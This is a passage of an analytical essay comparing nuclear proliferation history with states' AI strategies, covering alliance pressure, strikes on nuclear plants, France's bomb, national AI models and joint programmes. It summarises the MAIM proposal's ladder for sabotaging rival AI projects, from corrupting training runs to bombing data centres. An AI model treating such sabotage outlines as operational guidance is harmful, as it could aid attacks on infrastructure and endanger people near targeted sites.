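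South Korea's interest in a bomb also returned quickly. In 1977 President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops from the country. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give his country the same nuclear protection as Japan. South Korea already had it, along with American nuclear weapons on its own territory, and the ambassador complained to Washington about the ignorance of senior officials. Carter shelved the withdrawal in 1979. Even so, South Korean scientists secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982, which their government admitted only in 2004.

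### Taiwan, 1976 to 1988

Taiwan began nuclear weapons research after China's first test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada of the type that had supplied India's plutonium, and its scientists built a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976, after American officials learned of suspicious work there, Taiwan promised not to reprocess fuel. The United States pressed harder in 1977, and Taiwan temporarily shut down the reactor and dismantled the laboratory. Washington could threaten to cut off Taiwan's arms supplies and the fuel for its American power reactors, which produced a growing share of the island's electricity.

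The United States then withdrew its protection, recognising the government in Beijing on 1 January 1979 and letting its defence treaty with Taiwan lapse a year later. By 1987 Taiwanese scientists were secretly building another installation to separate plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988 with evidence of the work. Washington confronted Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, who closed the research reactor permanently. There is no public evidence that the programme has resumed.

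Taiwan is the hardest case to explain by alliances. The United States had no defense treaty with Taiwan left to threaten in 1988, but Taiwan still bought American weapons and fuel. The case also shows how much pressure depends on intelligence, since Taiwan resumed its nuclear weapons work despite its 1976 promise and an insider had to reveal it.

The three cases support a combination of the two arguments. Threats stopped particular purchases and plants when the ally depended on the United States for several things at once, but they did not remove the ally's motive, and its interest returned when American protection looked doubtful. Korda (2018) similarly concludes from the history of alliances that relying only on guarantees or only on threats encourages an ally to hedge.

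### What the statistical studies found

Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees significantly reduced states' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. The effect is hard to measure because leading states don't give guarantees at random. States in danger are more likely both to receive protection and to want a bomb, which would make guarantees look less effective than they are. But a leading state may prefer to protect states that have already agreed not to seek nuclear weapons, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are.

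*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, using Miller's own list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. He divided the period in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made such sanctions a credible threat. After that, sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way but deterred states from starting new ones.

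The two findings are compatible because of a selection effect. States that depend on the United States expect to suffer from sanctions and never start weapons programmes, so the only states left to punish are isolated ones that can withstand sanctions. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. Sanctions cannot explain the whole decline, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and suppliers tightened their export controls in the same decade. Lanoszka also notes that Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have learned much from their example.

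A credible threat can still stop an ongoing nuclear weapons programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk, according to case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan in Miller, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*. The United States must also be willing to enforce the threat. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over an enrichment plant, but resumed the aid two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

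*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were most likely to do so when the two had a history of violent conflict, the target's government was highly autocratic, and their foreign policies were opposed. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers reproduced the figure in 2020 from the original data and code. In a logit model, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, a coefficient of that size would mean odds about 17 times higher, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to more than 100 times because such cases are rare. The study also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers.

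### Strikes on nuclear plants

Leading powers have considered strikes more often than they have carried them out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that President Kennedy's officials discussed attacking Chinese nuclear plants with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs. The Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, and in the 1970s asked for American help to attack a South African enrichment plant. Several of the attacks that took place were by one non-leading state on another.

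| Target | Attacker | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water plant in occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Britain, the United States and Norwegian saboteurs | Repeated delays to the German programme |
| Osiraq reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Loss of the reactor, followed by a larger secret programme |
| Bushehr power plant, Iran, 1984–88 | Iraq | Heavy damage to an unfinished civilian plant |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | United States | Heavy damage to known sites; other sites untouched |
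| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | Loss of the reactor, with no known attempt to rebuild |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Heavy damage; no confirmed account of the enriched uranium |

Israel bombed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had placed the reactor under international inspection, and French technicians worked there, so it would have been difficult for Iraq to hide making plutonium for weapons. Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and could have expelled the inspectors and technicians.

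The raid closed Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium but made Iraq more determined to find another way to build a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that before 1981 Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. After the raid, Saddam ordered a secret one based on uranium enrichment. It grew to thousands of staff and went largely unnoticed abroad. American bombers missed parts of it in 1991 because the United States didn't know they existed. The programme ended only after Iraq lost the war and inspectors found and dismantled those parts.

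Fuhrmann and Kreps also examined sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays, while wartime strikes caused less delay because bombs missed or attackers lacked intelligence. The successful strikes came early, when the target country had one essential plant and was still far from a weapon. Iraq and Syria fitted that description, but Iran in 2025 did not.

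Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz on 22 June. A leaked early American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Neither figure accounts for Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. In July Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who at the end of the year still could not confirm where the material was. United Nations sanctions returned in September. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026, so neither government seems to have thought that the first strikes were enough.

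Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to at least some of their plants. A state that has not decided to build a bomb could conclude from these cases that openness helps an attacker choose targets and that an unfinished programme is the most dangerous kind to have.

### Trade threats against digital rules

In AI, leading states have so far relied on trade pressure more than on military force. The clearest case is the dispute over Canada's 3 per cent digital services tax on the Canadian revenue of large technology companies, most of them American. The first payments, covering the years since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Two days later the Canadian government announced that it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed.

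Canada gained little beyond the talks. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 per cent, and in October Trump broke off the talks again over a Canadian advertisement. The threat worked quickly because about three-quarters of Canada's exports went to the United States.

On 25 August 2025 Trump extended the threat to any country whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. He promised to impose tariffs on such countries and restrict exports of American chips to them. A government that regulated AI could thus lose access to the chips it needed. In November South Korea promised, as part of a wider agreement with Washington, not to discriminate against American companies in its laws on online platforms. The same document reaffirmed American nuclear protection of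 South Korea, although it did not make either commitment conditional on the other.

The effect of American pressure on AI law itself is harder to establish. The European Commission maintained that such pressure would not decide European rules, and fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. Two months later it proposed postponing the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. European companies and several member governments had also asked for a delay because the technical standards weren't ready, so the American threats may have helped the proposal without causing it.

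China has used trade in the same way, with less success. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian coal, barley, wine and other goods worth about A$20 billion a year, and the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of fourteen grievances that included the Huawei ban. Australia kept the ban. Its coal and barley exporters found other buyers, though many winemakers did not, and China had lifted almost all the restrictions by the end of 2024.

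Canada and Australia were both rich US allies with much to lose. Australia could sell much of its coal and barley elsewhere and had US support, whereas Canada faced pressure from the United States, its own protector, and had no other market of similar size nearby. A state's ability to keep an AI rule therefore depends partly on how widely it spreads its trade, including trade unrelated to AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

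The idea of sabotaging a rival's nuclear programme has a counterpart in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that leading powers will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

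Their argument begins with superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state built and controlled such a system, it could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore act before the project was finished, and since a state would know this, it would not try for a monopoly. The proposed means of attack form a ladder:

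1. Spies collect information on a rival's AI developers.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt data, models or training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centre or its power supply.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases. They argue that defending data centres is impractical, because missiles can reach any building above ground, and putting a giant data centre underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They compare such protection to the missile defences that the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972, and suggest that states agree not to try it.

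MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens an attack on something that is not yet a weapon. Its nearest precedents are the attacks on nuclear facilities at Osiraq and Natanz. Like Osiraq, a large AI training site is a single, visible target, and it uses as much power as a city. But an attacker would need to know when an ordinary commercial project had become a bid for dominance, which is hard to judge because developers improve their models continually. A finished model is also easy to copy to other sites, so bombing the training site might achieve nothing.

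Past strikes also suggest a problem for states that host data centres, which the proposal does not resolve. No state has bombed the nuclear plants of a nuclear-armed rival to stop its programme, although the Soviet Union considered doing so in China. If the United States and China also avoid striking each other's territory for fear of nuclear retaliation, China could attack an American project's data centre in a third country at less risk than one in Texas. This is an inference, but Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026 showed that an American company's buildings can make their host country a target in a war.

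Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. That advice suits Saudi Arabia better than Singapore, which has no remote land. A remote site also does more to protect people than to protect the host's economy, because an attack on the power supply could black out homes and hospitals on the same grid.

Their proposal for inspections might help hosts more. Leading powers would let rivals verify which data centres only run existing AI services and which train potentially dangerous models, so that rivals could leave the first kind alone. A host could ask for such checks before approving a site and refuse tenants that rejected them. The host would need the operator's cooperation, and an American company would be unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine its computers without Washington's consent.

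### Restraint without protection

In the nuclear bargain, an ally gave up the bomb in return for the leading state's promise to defend it. To make the promise credible, the leading state also stationed troops and warheads on the ally's territory and gave it a role in nuclear planning. West Germany received all three. South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division.

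Leading states already ask others for restraint in AI. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power most countries could buy, and the UAE's G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get American technology. In return, states have received chips and access to models. No leading power has offered to defend a state against AI-enabled attacks, or to guarantee it continued use of the best models, in exchange for not developing its own. NATO decided in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, so the clause would presumably cover an attack carried out with AI. But that protection doesn't depend on members' AI policies, and countries outside the alliance don't have it.

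One reason is that most non-leading states would gain little by offering restraint. Adenauer and Park could bargain because West Germany and South Korea might really have built a bomb, and Washington feared the consequences. Few governments could credibly threaten to build a frontier model, and a promise not to try is worth little to a leader. Another reason is that an AI guarantee has no obvious equivalent of soldiers at the border. The closest would be a copy of a leading model in a data centre that the ally controls and the leader cannot switch off. Google already sells Gemini models for data centres with no internet connection, but it does so under commercial contracts, and customers need the cooperation of both Google and Washington for each new version.

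## Building a national programme

A state that doubts a leader's promises, or never received any, can try to build the technology itself. States that wanted nuclear weapons had to solve the engineering problems and avoid being stopped, and their approach depended on who might stop them.

### Four ways to seek the bomb

The MIT political scientist Vipin Narang sorted these approaches into four strategies in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) and later in a book, *Seeking the Bomb*. A state that sprints builds a weapon openly and as fast as possible, as France did from 1958. A state that hedges acquires expertise and facilities but stops short of a weapon. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, worked towards a bomb until the late 1960s. According to Switzer's review *Seeking The Bomb* (2024), it stopped because Swedes could not agree on whether a bomb would make them safer, and technical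 problems and foreign pressure were not decisive.

In sheltered pursuit, a major power tolerates a state's nuclear weapons programme because it needs that state for something else. Israel built its bomb in the 1960s using a French-supplied reactor at Dimona. American officials pressed for inspections, but in 1969 President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that the United States would stop pressing if Israel neither tested nor announced a weapon. States without a protector have to hide their programmes. South Africa secretly built six bombs, mostly in the 1980s, then dismantled them and disclosed the programme in 1993.

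Narang counts at least 29 states that have taken steps towards a nuclear bomb, 19 that actively tried to build one and 10 that succeeded, MIT News reports. Six of the ten sprinted (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India), and three had shelter (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea). Ten states tried to hide their programmes, and only South Africa got a bomb. These three groups account for all 19 attempts, so every state that sprinted or had shelter succeeded.

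These success rates don't mean that a weak state should sprint. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, explains that Narang's theory predicts a state's strategy from a series of questions:

1. Does the state face an acute threat? If not, it keeps a distant option open.
2. Does a great power formally guarantee its security? If so, it hedges against losing the guarantee.
3. Do its politicians agree on wanting a bomb? If not, it hedges until they do.
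4. Can outsiders stop it by force or sanctions? If not, it sprints.
5. Will a major power shield it? If so, it builds under that protection, and otherwise it hides.

Sprinters succeed largely because a state can sprint only if others cannot stop it. Narang's theory matches more than 85 per cent of the historical cases, but Switzer regards it as a rule of thumb. He objects, among other things, that a signed guarantee matters less than whether the protected state believes it, and West Germany and South Korea both sought a bomb while American troops were defending them. Shaw adds that the theory cannot explain why most states never considered a weapon, since Narang studied only those that did.

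### How France built its bomb

De Gaulle's provisional government founded France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, on 18 October 1945 and included defence in its mission, but nearly all the CEA's scientists opposed military work. French scientists had worked on the wartime atomic project in Canada but not at Los Alamos. According to *France's Nuclear Stance* (Journé, 2011), many officers and politicians also thought that the wars in Indochina and Algeria left no money for a long programme.

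The programme grew before any head of government had formally approved it. In 1952 parliament voted money for reactors that could make plutonium, at Marcoule in the Rhône valley. On 20 May 1955 two ministers signed a secret memorandum that gave the CEA responsibility for developing weapons and let the defence ministry covertly transfer funds to it. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American financial pressure forced Britain, and with it France, to halt their invasion of Egypt. On 30 November a second secret agreement added prototypes and tests to the CEA's work.

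On 11 April 1958, French Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered a nuclear test. De Gaulle returned to power in June and publicly made the bomb a priority the next month. On 13 February 1960, France exploded a plutonium device of about 70 kilotons at Reggane in the Algerian Sahara. The secret preparatory work had taken longer than the work that followed.

France also wanted highly enriched uranium for hydrogen bombs, but the United States would not supply it for weapons. French engineers therefore built a gaseous diffusion plant at Pierrelatte, near Marcoule. The plant pumped uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, which molecules containing uranium-235 cross slightly more often because they are lighter. Each stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 per cent. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 means raising that ratio about 1,260-fold,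 which takes at least 1,670 stages in theory and several thousand in practice. Pierrelatte produced its first weapons-grade uranium in 1967, and France tested a hydrogen bomb the following year. The government decided in 1996 to dismantle the plant, according to FAS's *France*.

Pierrelatte ran far over budget, and in July 1962 the opposition tabled a motion of censure over its cost. Two weeks after France's first nuclear test, an internal French paper, later published by the Wilson Center, had warned that a few dozen atomic bombs on short-range aircraft would cost hundreds of billions of francs. Missiles able to threaten Moscow would cost another 500 billion and take eight to ten more years, during which the superpowers might move further ahead. These figures must be in old francs, since 500 billion new francs would have exceeded France's annual output. The missiles would therefore have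 cost about $1 billion.

In the mid-1960s the nuclear force accounted for around half of France's spending on military equipment. Its share of the whole defence budget later settled at about a tenth. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* puts French nuclear spending at €5.6 billion in 2023, roughly an eighth of that year's defence budget. Britain accepted dependence on American missiles and spent less. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, contrasts Britain's "operational independence" with the French insistence on building every component at home.

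### Foreign help for an independent force

France relied on some foreign help in the early years of its nuclear programme. Its first nuclear bomber, the Mirage IV, needed refuelling in flight, and in 1962 the United States agreed to sell France twelve tanker aircraft. Pelopidas and Philippe found in *Unfit for purpose* (2020) that the guidance units in France's first land-based missiles relied on American patents and know-how. The French weapons scientist Pierre Billaud later wrote that in 1967 a British physicist, William Cook, confirmed that one of the hydrogen bomb designs French scientists were considering was right.

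From the early 1970s, the Nixon administration secretly helped France with its missiles and warheads. American law restricted the sharing of weapon designs, so French scientists described their plans and American scientists told them whether they were on the wrong track, a method known as "negative guidance". Richard Ullman, a Princeton professor, made the arrangement public in 1989. In 1974 the United States also gave French planners the locations of Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites. Like Britain, France received such help only after showing that it could build a bomb without it.

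### What the French force achieved

Pelopidas and Philippe argue that France had no credible deterrent before 1974. By their calculation, the Mirage IV could not reach Moscow. The route from its base at Cambrai was about 2,650 kilometres. Refuelling extended the plane's range by about 480 kilometres, which left some 2,170 to fly on its own tanks. It carried 15,000 litres of fuel and burned about 11 litres a kilometre, enough to fly roughly 1,380 kilometres. Other French accounts hold that the bomber could reach most of its targets and return.

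The air force had expected to attack alongside the Americans and British. A staff note of 1959 estimated that France needed about 40 bombers to destroy two of twenty Soviet cities in a joint attack, and at least 316 to attack alone. France deployed 36 bombers. General Pierre Gallois, a leading French strategist, thought even a slight chance of a French strike would deter Moscow. But he also thought the weapons had to survive a surprise attack, and few would have survived one before France had missile submarines at sea.

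Some French officials had a different use in mind for France's nuclear force. Hervé Alphand, the ambassador in Washington, wrote in 1962 that it was mainly meant to trigger the use of American weapons without consulting the Americans. De Gaulle told a minister the following year that it was a "starter". A small, vulnerable force might have done this, because the United States would have had to consider what would follow a French launch, but no crisis tested the idea.

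The force also supported de Gaulle's foreign policy. In 1966 he withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated military command and told allied troops to leave France, though France stayed in the alliance. His reasons, according to Journé, included American opposition to the French bomb and the risk that the United States might draw France into a war against its interests. Nuclear weapons made the move easier to defend at home, but they can't have replaced American protection, because in 1966 France had only the Mirage IV bomber to deliver them. France's location probably mattered more, because American and West German troops stood between it and the Soviet army, and their governments could hardly defend West Germany without also shielding France.

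When France left NATO's integrated command, its troops in West Germany lost access to American battlefield warheads, so de Gaulle ordered French ones. The Pluton missile, in service from 1974, had a range of 120 kilometres, so it would have landed mostly on German soil, which alarmed the West Germans. But that year NATO formally acknowledged that the French force contributed to the alliance's deterrence, which it had not done for the bomb alone.

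### Black Arrow

Britain approved a small satellite launcher, Black Arrow, in 1964. It burned kerosene with hydrogen peroxide, a combination British engineers already knew from a research rocket, and the programme cost only about £9 million. The first launch, from Woomera in Australia in 1969, failed. The second, a suborbital test, succeeded, but the third failed to reach orbit.

On 29 July 1971 the aerospace minister, Frederick Corfield, told parliament that the programme would end. The last rocket was already on its way to Australia, so the government allowed the launch, which put the satellite Prospero into orbit on 28 October. Britain is still the only country to have developed its own satellite launcher and then given it up.

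William Penney, who had led the work on the British atomic bomb, reviewed Black Arrow for the government and advised against continuing. The rocket could carry little more than 100 kilograms into a low orbit, while the Intelsat IV communications satellites launched that year weighed about 1,400 kilograms each. Britain would have launched only about one rocket a year, so each launch would have had to cover a full year's cost of the engineers, factory and test stands. NASA was willing to sell launches on its small Scout rocket for less, and Britain used a Scout to launch its next technology satellite, Miranda, in 1974.

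Black Arrow had no military role, because Britain already had Polaris. France's launcher grew out of its missile programme, so France was already paying for much of the engineering. Britain's decision to cancel Black Arrow made sense as long as the United States kept selling launches on acceptable terms, which it did for British research satellites. France and West Germany had more reason to worry when the United States attached commercial restrictions to the launch of their Symphonie satellites. Britain lost the chance to build on Black Arrow, but a larger rocket would have needed much more money, as well as customers that Britain did not have.

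### National AI models

Governments that back a national AI model face a decision similar to Britain's in 1971, because foreign companies sell better models. The French company Mistral AI, founded in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, relies mostly on private money. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. It trained its Mistral Large 3 model, published in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would take more than two and a half years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre with 13,800 newer Nvidia chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris.

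South Korea is using a state competition to build national AI models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams and set aside about 530 billion won ($380 million) for chips, data and other support. It asked the teams to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models and planned to eliminate teams at regular reviews. Each team that needed chips got about 500 Nvidia processors to start with. LG's K-EXAONE did best in the first review, in January 2026.

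India spreads its money more widely. Chatham House puts the budget of India's national AI strategy at $1.25 billion, which goes to public-private partnerships and homegrown models, to widen access beyond the big cities. The government gave the start-up Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, a subsidy of about 990 million rupees ($11 million). If all the chips ran for the whole period at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a quarter of the Californian threshold. In February 2026, Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters, trained with an emphasis on Indian languages.

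The firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge into its Intelligence Index. The scores below date from early 2026, soon after each model appeared.

| | Mistral Large 3 | K-EXAONE | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | €1.7 billion, private | Share of 530 billion won, public, plus LG's own money | $11 million chip subsidy, plus private investment |
| Training chips | 3,000 Nvidia H200s | About 500 Nvidia chips at first from the state | Up to 4,096 Nvidia H100s |
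| Index score, approximate | 23 | 32 | 18 |
| Best model at the time | 50 | 50 | 57 |

None of these models scored close to the leaders. LG's K-EXAONE scored highest among them, although it had less money behind it than Mistral did. That comparison is not quite fair, because K-EXAONE works through a problem at length before it answers and Mistral Large 3 does not. The leaders and these developers have all released newer models since, and Artificial Analysis sometimes changes its tests, so the scores measure the gap only at the start of the year.

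The gap in spending is much larger. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day. Mistral's 2025 funding round would cover about one day of that spending, India's AI programme about 15 hours, and the Korean competition less than five hours. Most of the American money goes to data centres that serve customers around the world, so the total overstates what the companies spend on training models. Even so, national programmes as small as these cannot repeatedly train models as large as the American companies' models.

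### What a weaker model is good for

A national model can be useful without matching the frontier, because tasks such as summarising reports, searching archives and translating do not always need the strongest model. France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026 that lets the military run its models on French-controlled computers, so classified documents need not pass through an American service. Indian ministries could use Sarvam's models in languages that foreign developers serve less well. Mistral's and Sarvam's models would also have kept running during the Anthropic suspension of June 2026.

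Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that the AI competition is two contests: the United States and China compete for the best models, while other states need only sufficient AI and can get it without a frontier model of their own. Much of this depends on freely published models keeping up with the leading ones, which may not last. What counts as sufficient also varies by task, and Leicht warns that a weaker model is a handicap against attackers with better ones.

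In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of building at home. Like Leicht, they advise states to secure access to the best foreign models and keep some domestic computing for critical services. They also favour smaller models adapted to national needs. Their publisher, the Tony Blair Institute, has received large donations from Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments.

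### What stays foreign

Mistral, LG and Sarvam all depend on Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips and the software that runs them. Mistral's shareholders include American venture funds and Nvidia. Chatham House notes that most countries rely almost entirely on American companies for cloud computing, and thinks middle powers are unlikely to be able to develop national models without outside help. Song and colleagues warn that foreign companies now sell "sovereignty as a service", local versions of their clouds that look autonomous but can deepen dependence.

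Parts of a model can be foreign too. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped the internet company Naver from its competition because Naver's model contained an image-processing component from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models. Another contestant, Upstage, had to show its training records to rebut a claim that it had copied a Chinese model. Reusing foreign parts saves money, and developers everywhere do it. It also gives a state a working model that it can inspect and modify, and Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on closed ones. But engineers who start from someone else's parameters learn less about training a model from scratch, which is the skill South Korea was paying for.

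France could sustain its nuclear force once it had Pierrelatte and its own reactors, whereas an AI developer that wants to keep up has to buy new chips every few years. All three countries can import Nvidia's chips without an American licence today, but the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped India's purchases.

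## Building jointly with other states

France, India and South Korea each pay for their own AI models, but none of them can afford to keep training at the frontier. States that pool their money can share the cost of developing a technology, which does not rise with the number of users. Running an AI model costs more as more people use it, but training it costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for a joint laboratory on this point.

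Cooperation also has drawbacks. Defence economists use a rule of thumb that the total cost of developing a weapon rises with the square root of the number of partners. Four equal partners would together spend twice as much as one state alone, so each would pay half the original cost instead of a quarter. Much of the extra money goes on duplicate factories, because each government wants contracts for its own firms. Often nobody has the authority to settle disputes, and the partner that needs the result least can leave or refuse to pay more. Chatham House expects pooling to work best among states that face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce collective discipline. It thinks small groups may find this easier than large ones.

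### From Europa to Ariane

After cancelling its Blue Streak missile in 1960, Britain proposed using it as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. In 1962 Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia agreed to form the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build the rocket, which they called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second, West Germany the third and Italy the test satellites, and Australia provided the launch site at Woomera.

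Each government contracted its own firms to build its part of the rocket. ELDO's staff in Paris could coordinate the companies but not direct them, and nobody was responsible for making the three stages work together. Blue Streak flew well, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit. The second stage did not fire on two flights in 1967, and the third stage failed in 1968 and 1969. In 1970 all three stages worked, but the cover over the satellite did not come off, and its weight kept the rocket from reaching orbit. An improved version, Europa II, exploded in November 1971 on its first flight from Kourou in French Guiana. An inquiry traced the accident to the guidance computer and criticised ELDO's management.

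The members of the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) came to want different things from its Europa rocket. The rocket's estimated cost had more than doubled by 1966, when Britain cut its share from 39 to 27 per cent. Two years later Britain refused to commit any more money, because it expected to buy cheaper American launches. France wanted a launcher that no other state could withhold. ELDO abandoned Europa in April 1973.

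This left France and West Germany without a rocket for Symphonie, two communications satellites they had been developing since 1967. They asked the United States to launch the satellites, but Washington was wary of helping a competitor to Intelsat, the international satellite consortium in which an American company had the largest share, and agreed to launch them only as experiments. American rockets put them into orbit in 1974 and 1975. French officials had already been arguing for a European launcher, and the dispute helped them persuade the West German government, which was more interested in working with NASA.

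On 31 July 1973 European ministers agreed on a package deal in Brussels. France got a new rocket, later named Ariane; West Germany got a laboratory to fly on the American Space Shuttle; and Britain got a satellite for communications with ships. Each country paid most of the cost of the project it wanted and a smaller part of the others. France agreed to pay about 62 per cent of the cost of Ariane and to cover large overruns. In 1975 ten states signed the convention of the European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced ELDO and its sister organisation for space research.

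ESA still gave each country's firms contracts roughly in proportion to what their government paid, a rule known as geographical return. But the French space agency now managed the rocket, and one French company, Aérospatiale, was responsible for fitting its parts together. Ariane made its first flight, which succeeded, on 24 December 1979. A company called Arianespace began selling launches the next year, and in 1983 it launched a satellite for Intelsat. The United States had meanwhile chosen to rely on the Space Shuttle for commercial launches, and it withdrew the Shuttle from that market after the Challenger accident of 1986. Ariane launched about half of the world's commercial communications satellites in the 1990s.

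SpaceX later took much of this market with cheaper, reusable rockets. ESA members approved Ariane 6 in 2014 and planned to fly it in 2020, but it first flew in July 2024, a year after the last Ariane 5. Russia had withdrawn its Soyuz rockets from Kourou in 2022 in response to sanctions, and the smaller European rocket, Vega-C, was out of service after a failure. ESA therefore bought American launches for a space telescope and other missions. The European Union negotiated a security agreement with Washington and paid about €180 million for two SpaceX flights, which carried four of its navigation satellites in 2024. Geographical return had kept governments paying for Ariane, but it also helped make the new rocket expensive, because firms in thirteen countries build it. In 2023 ESA's members agreed to subsidise it by up to €340 million a year.

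### Urenco

In the 1960s, European power companies depended on the United States for enriched uranium. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the two isotopes of uranium by weight. On 4 March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo and agreed to develop and sell the technology together through a company, Urenco. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on matters such as exports and security.

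Centrifuges suited a partnership because each partner could have a plant in its own country without wasting much money. Reactor fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235 requires a ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 5.8 times that of natural uranium. A gaseous diffusion plant like the French one at Pierrelatte would need at least 411 stages to reach this ratio, while seven centrifuge stages are enough if each raises the ratio by 30 per cent. Centrifuges also use a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion does, and a plant can start small and add machines as orders come in. The British and Dutch plants opened in the 1970s and the German one in 1985.

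Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed by treaty to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco. All three had power companies that wanted the fuel, and the treaty let West Germany take part in enrichment on terms that reassured its neighbours. Urenco now has a little under a third of the world's enrichment capacity, including a plant in New Mexico. Its worst failure was a security breach in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took the centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

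### The Multilateral Force and Galileo

By 1963 the United States planned a joint NATO nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, of 25 ships with multinational crews and eight Polaris missiles each. Only West Germany strongly wanted the fleet. It was ready to pay about 40 per cent of the cost, but the United States would have kept a veto over any launch. Britain and France preferred their own weapons, and the Soviet Union objected to any German share. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew in 1964 and 1965 without serious trouble, so the obstacle was political.

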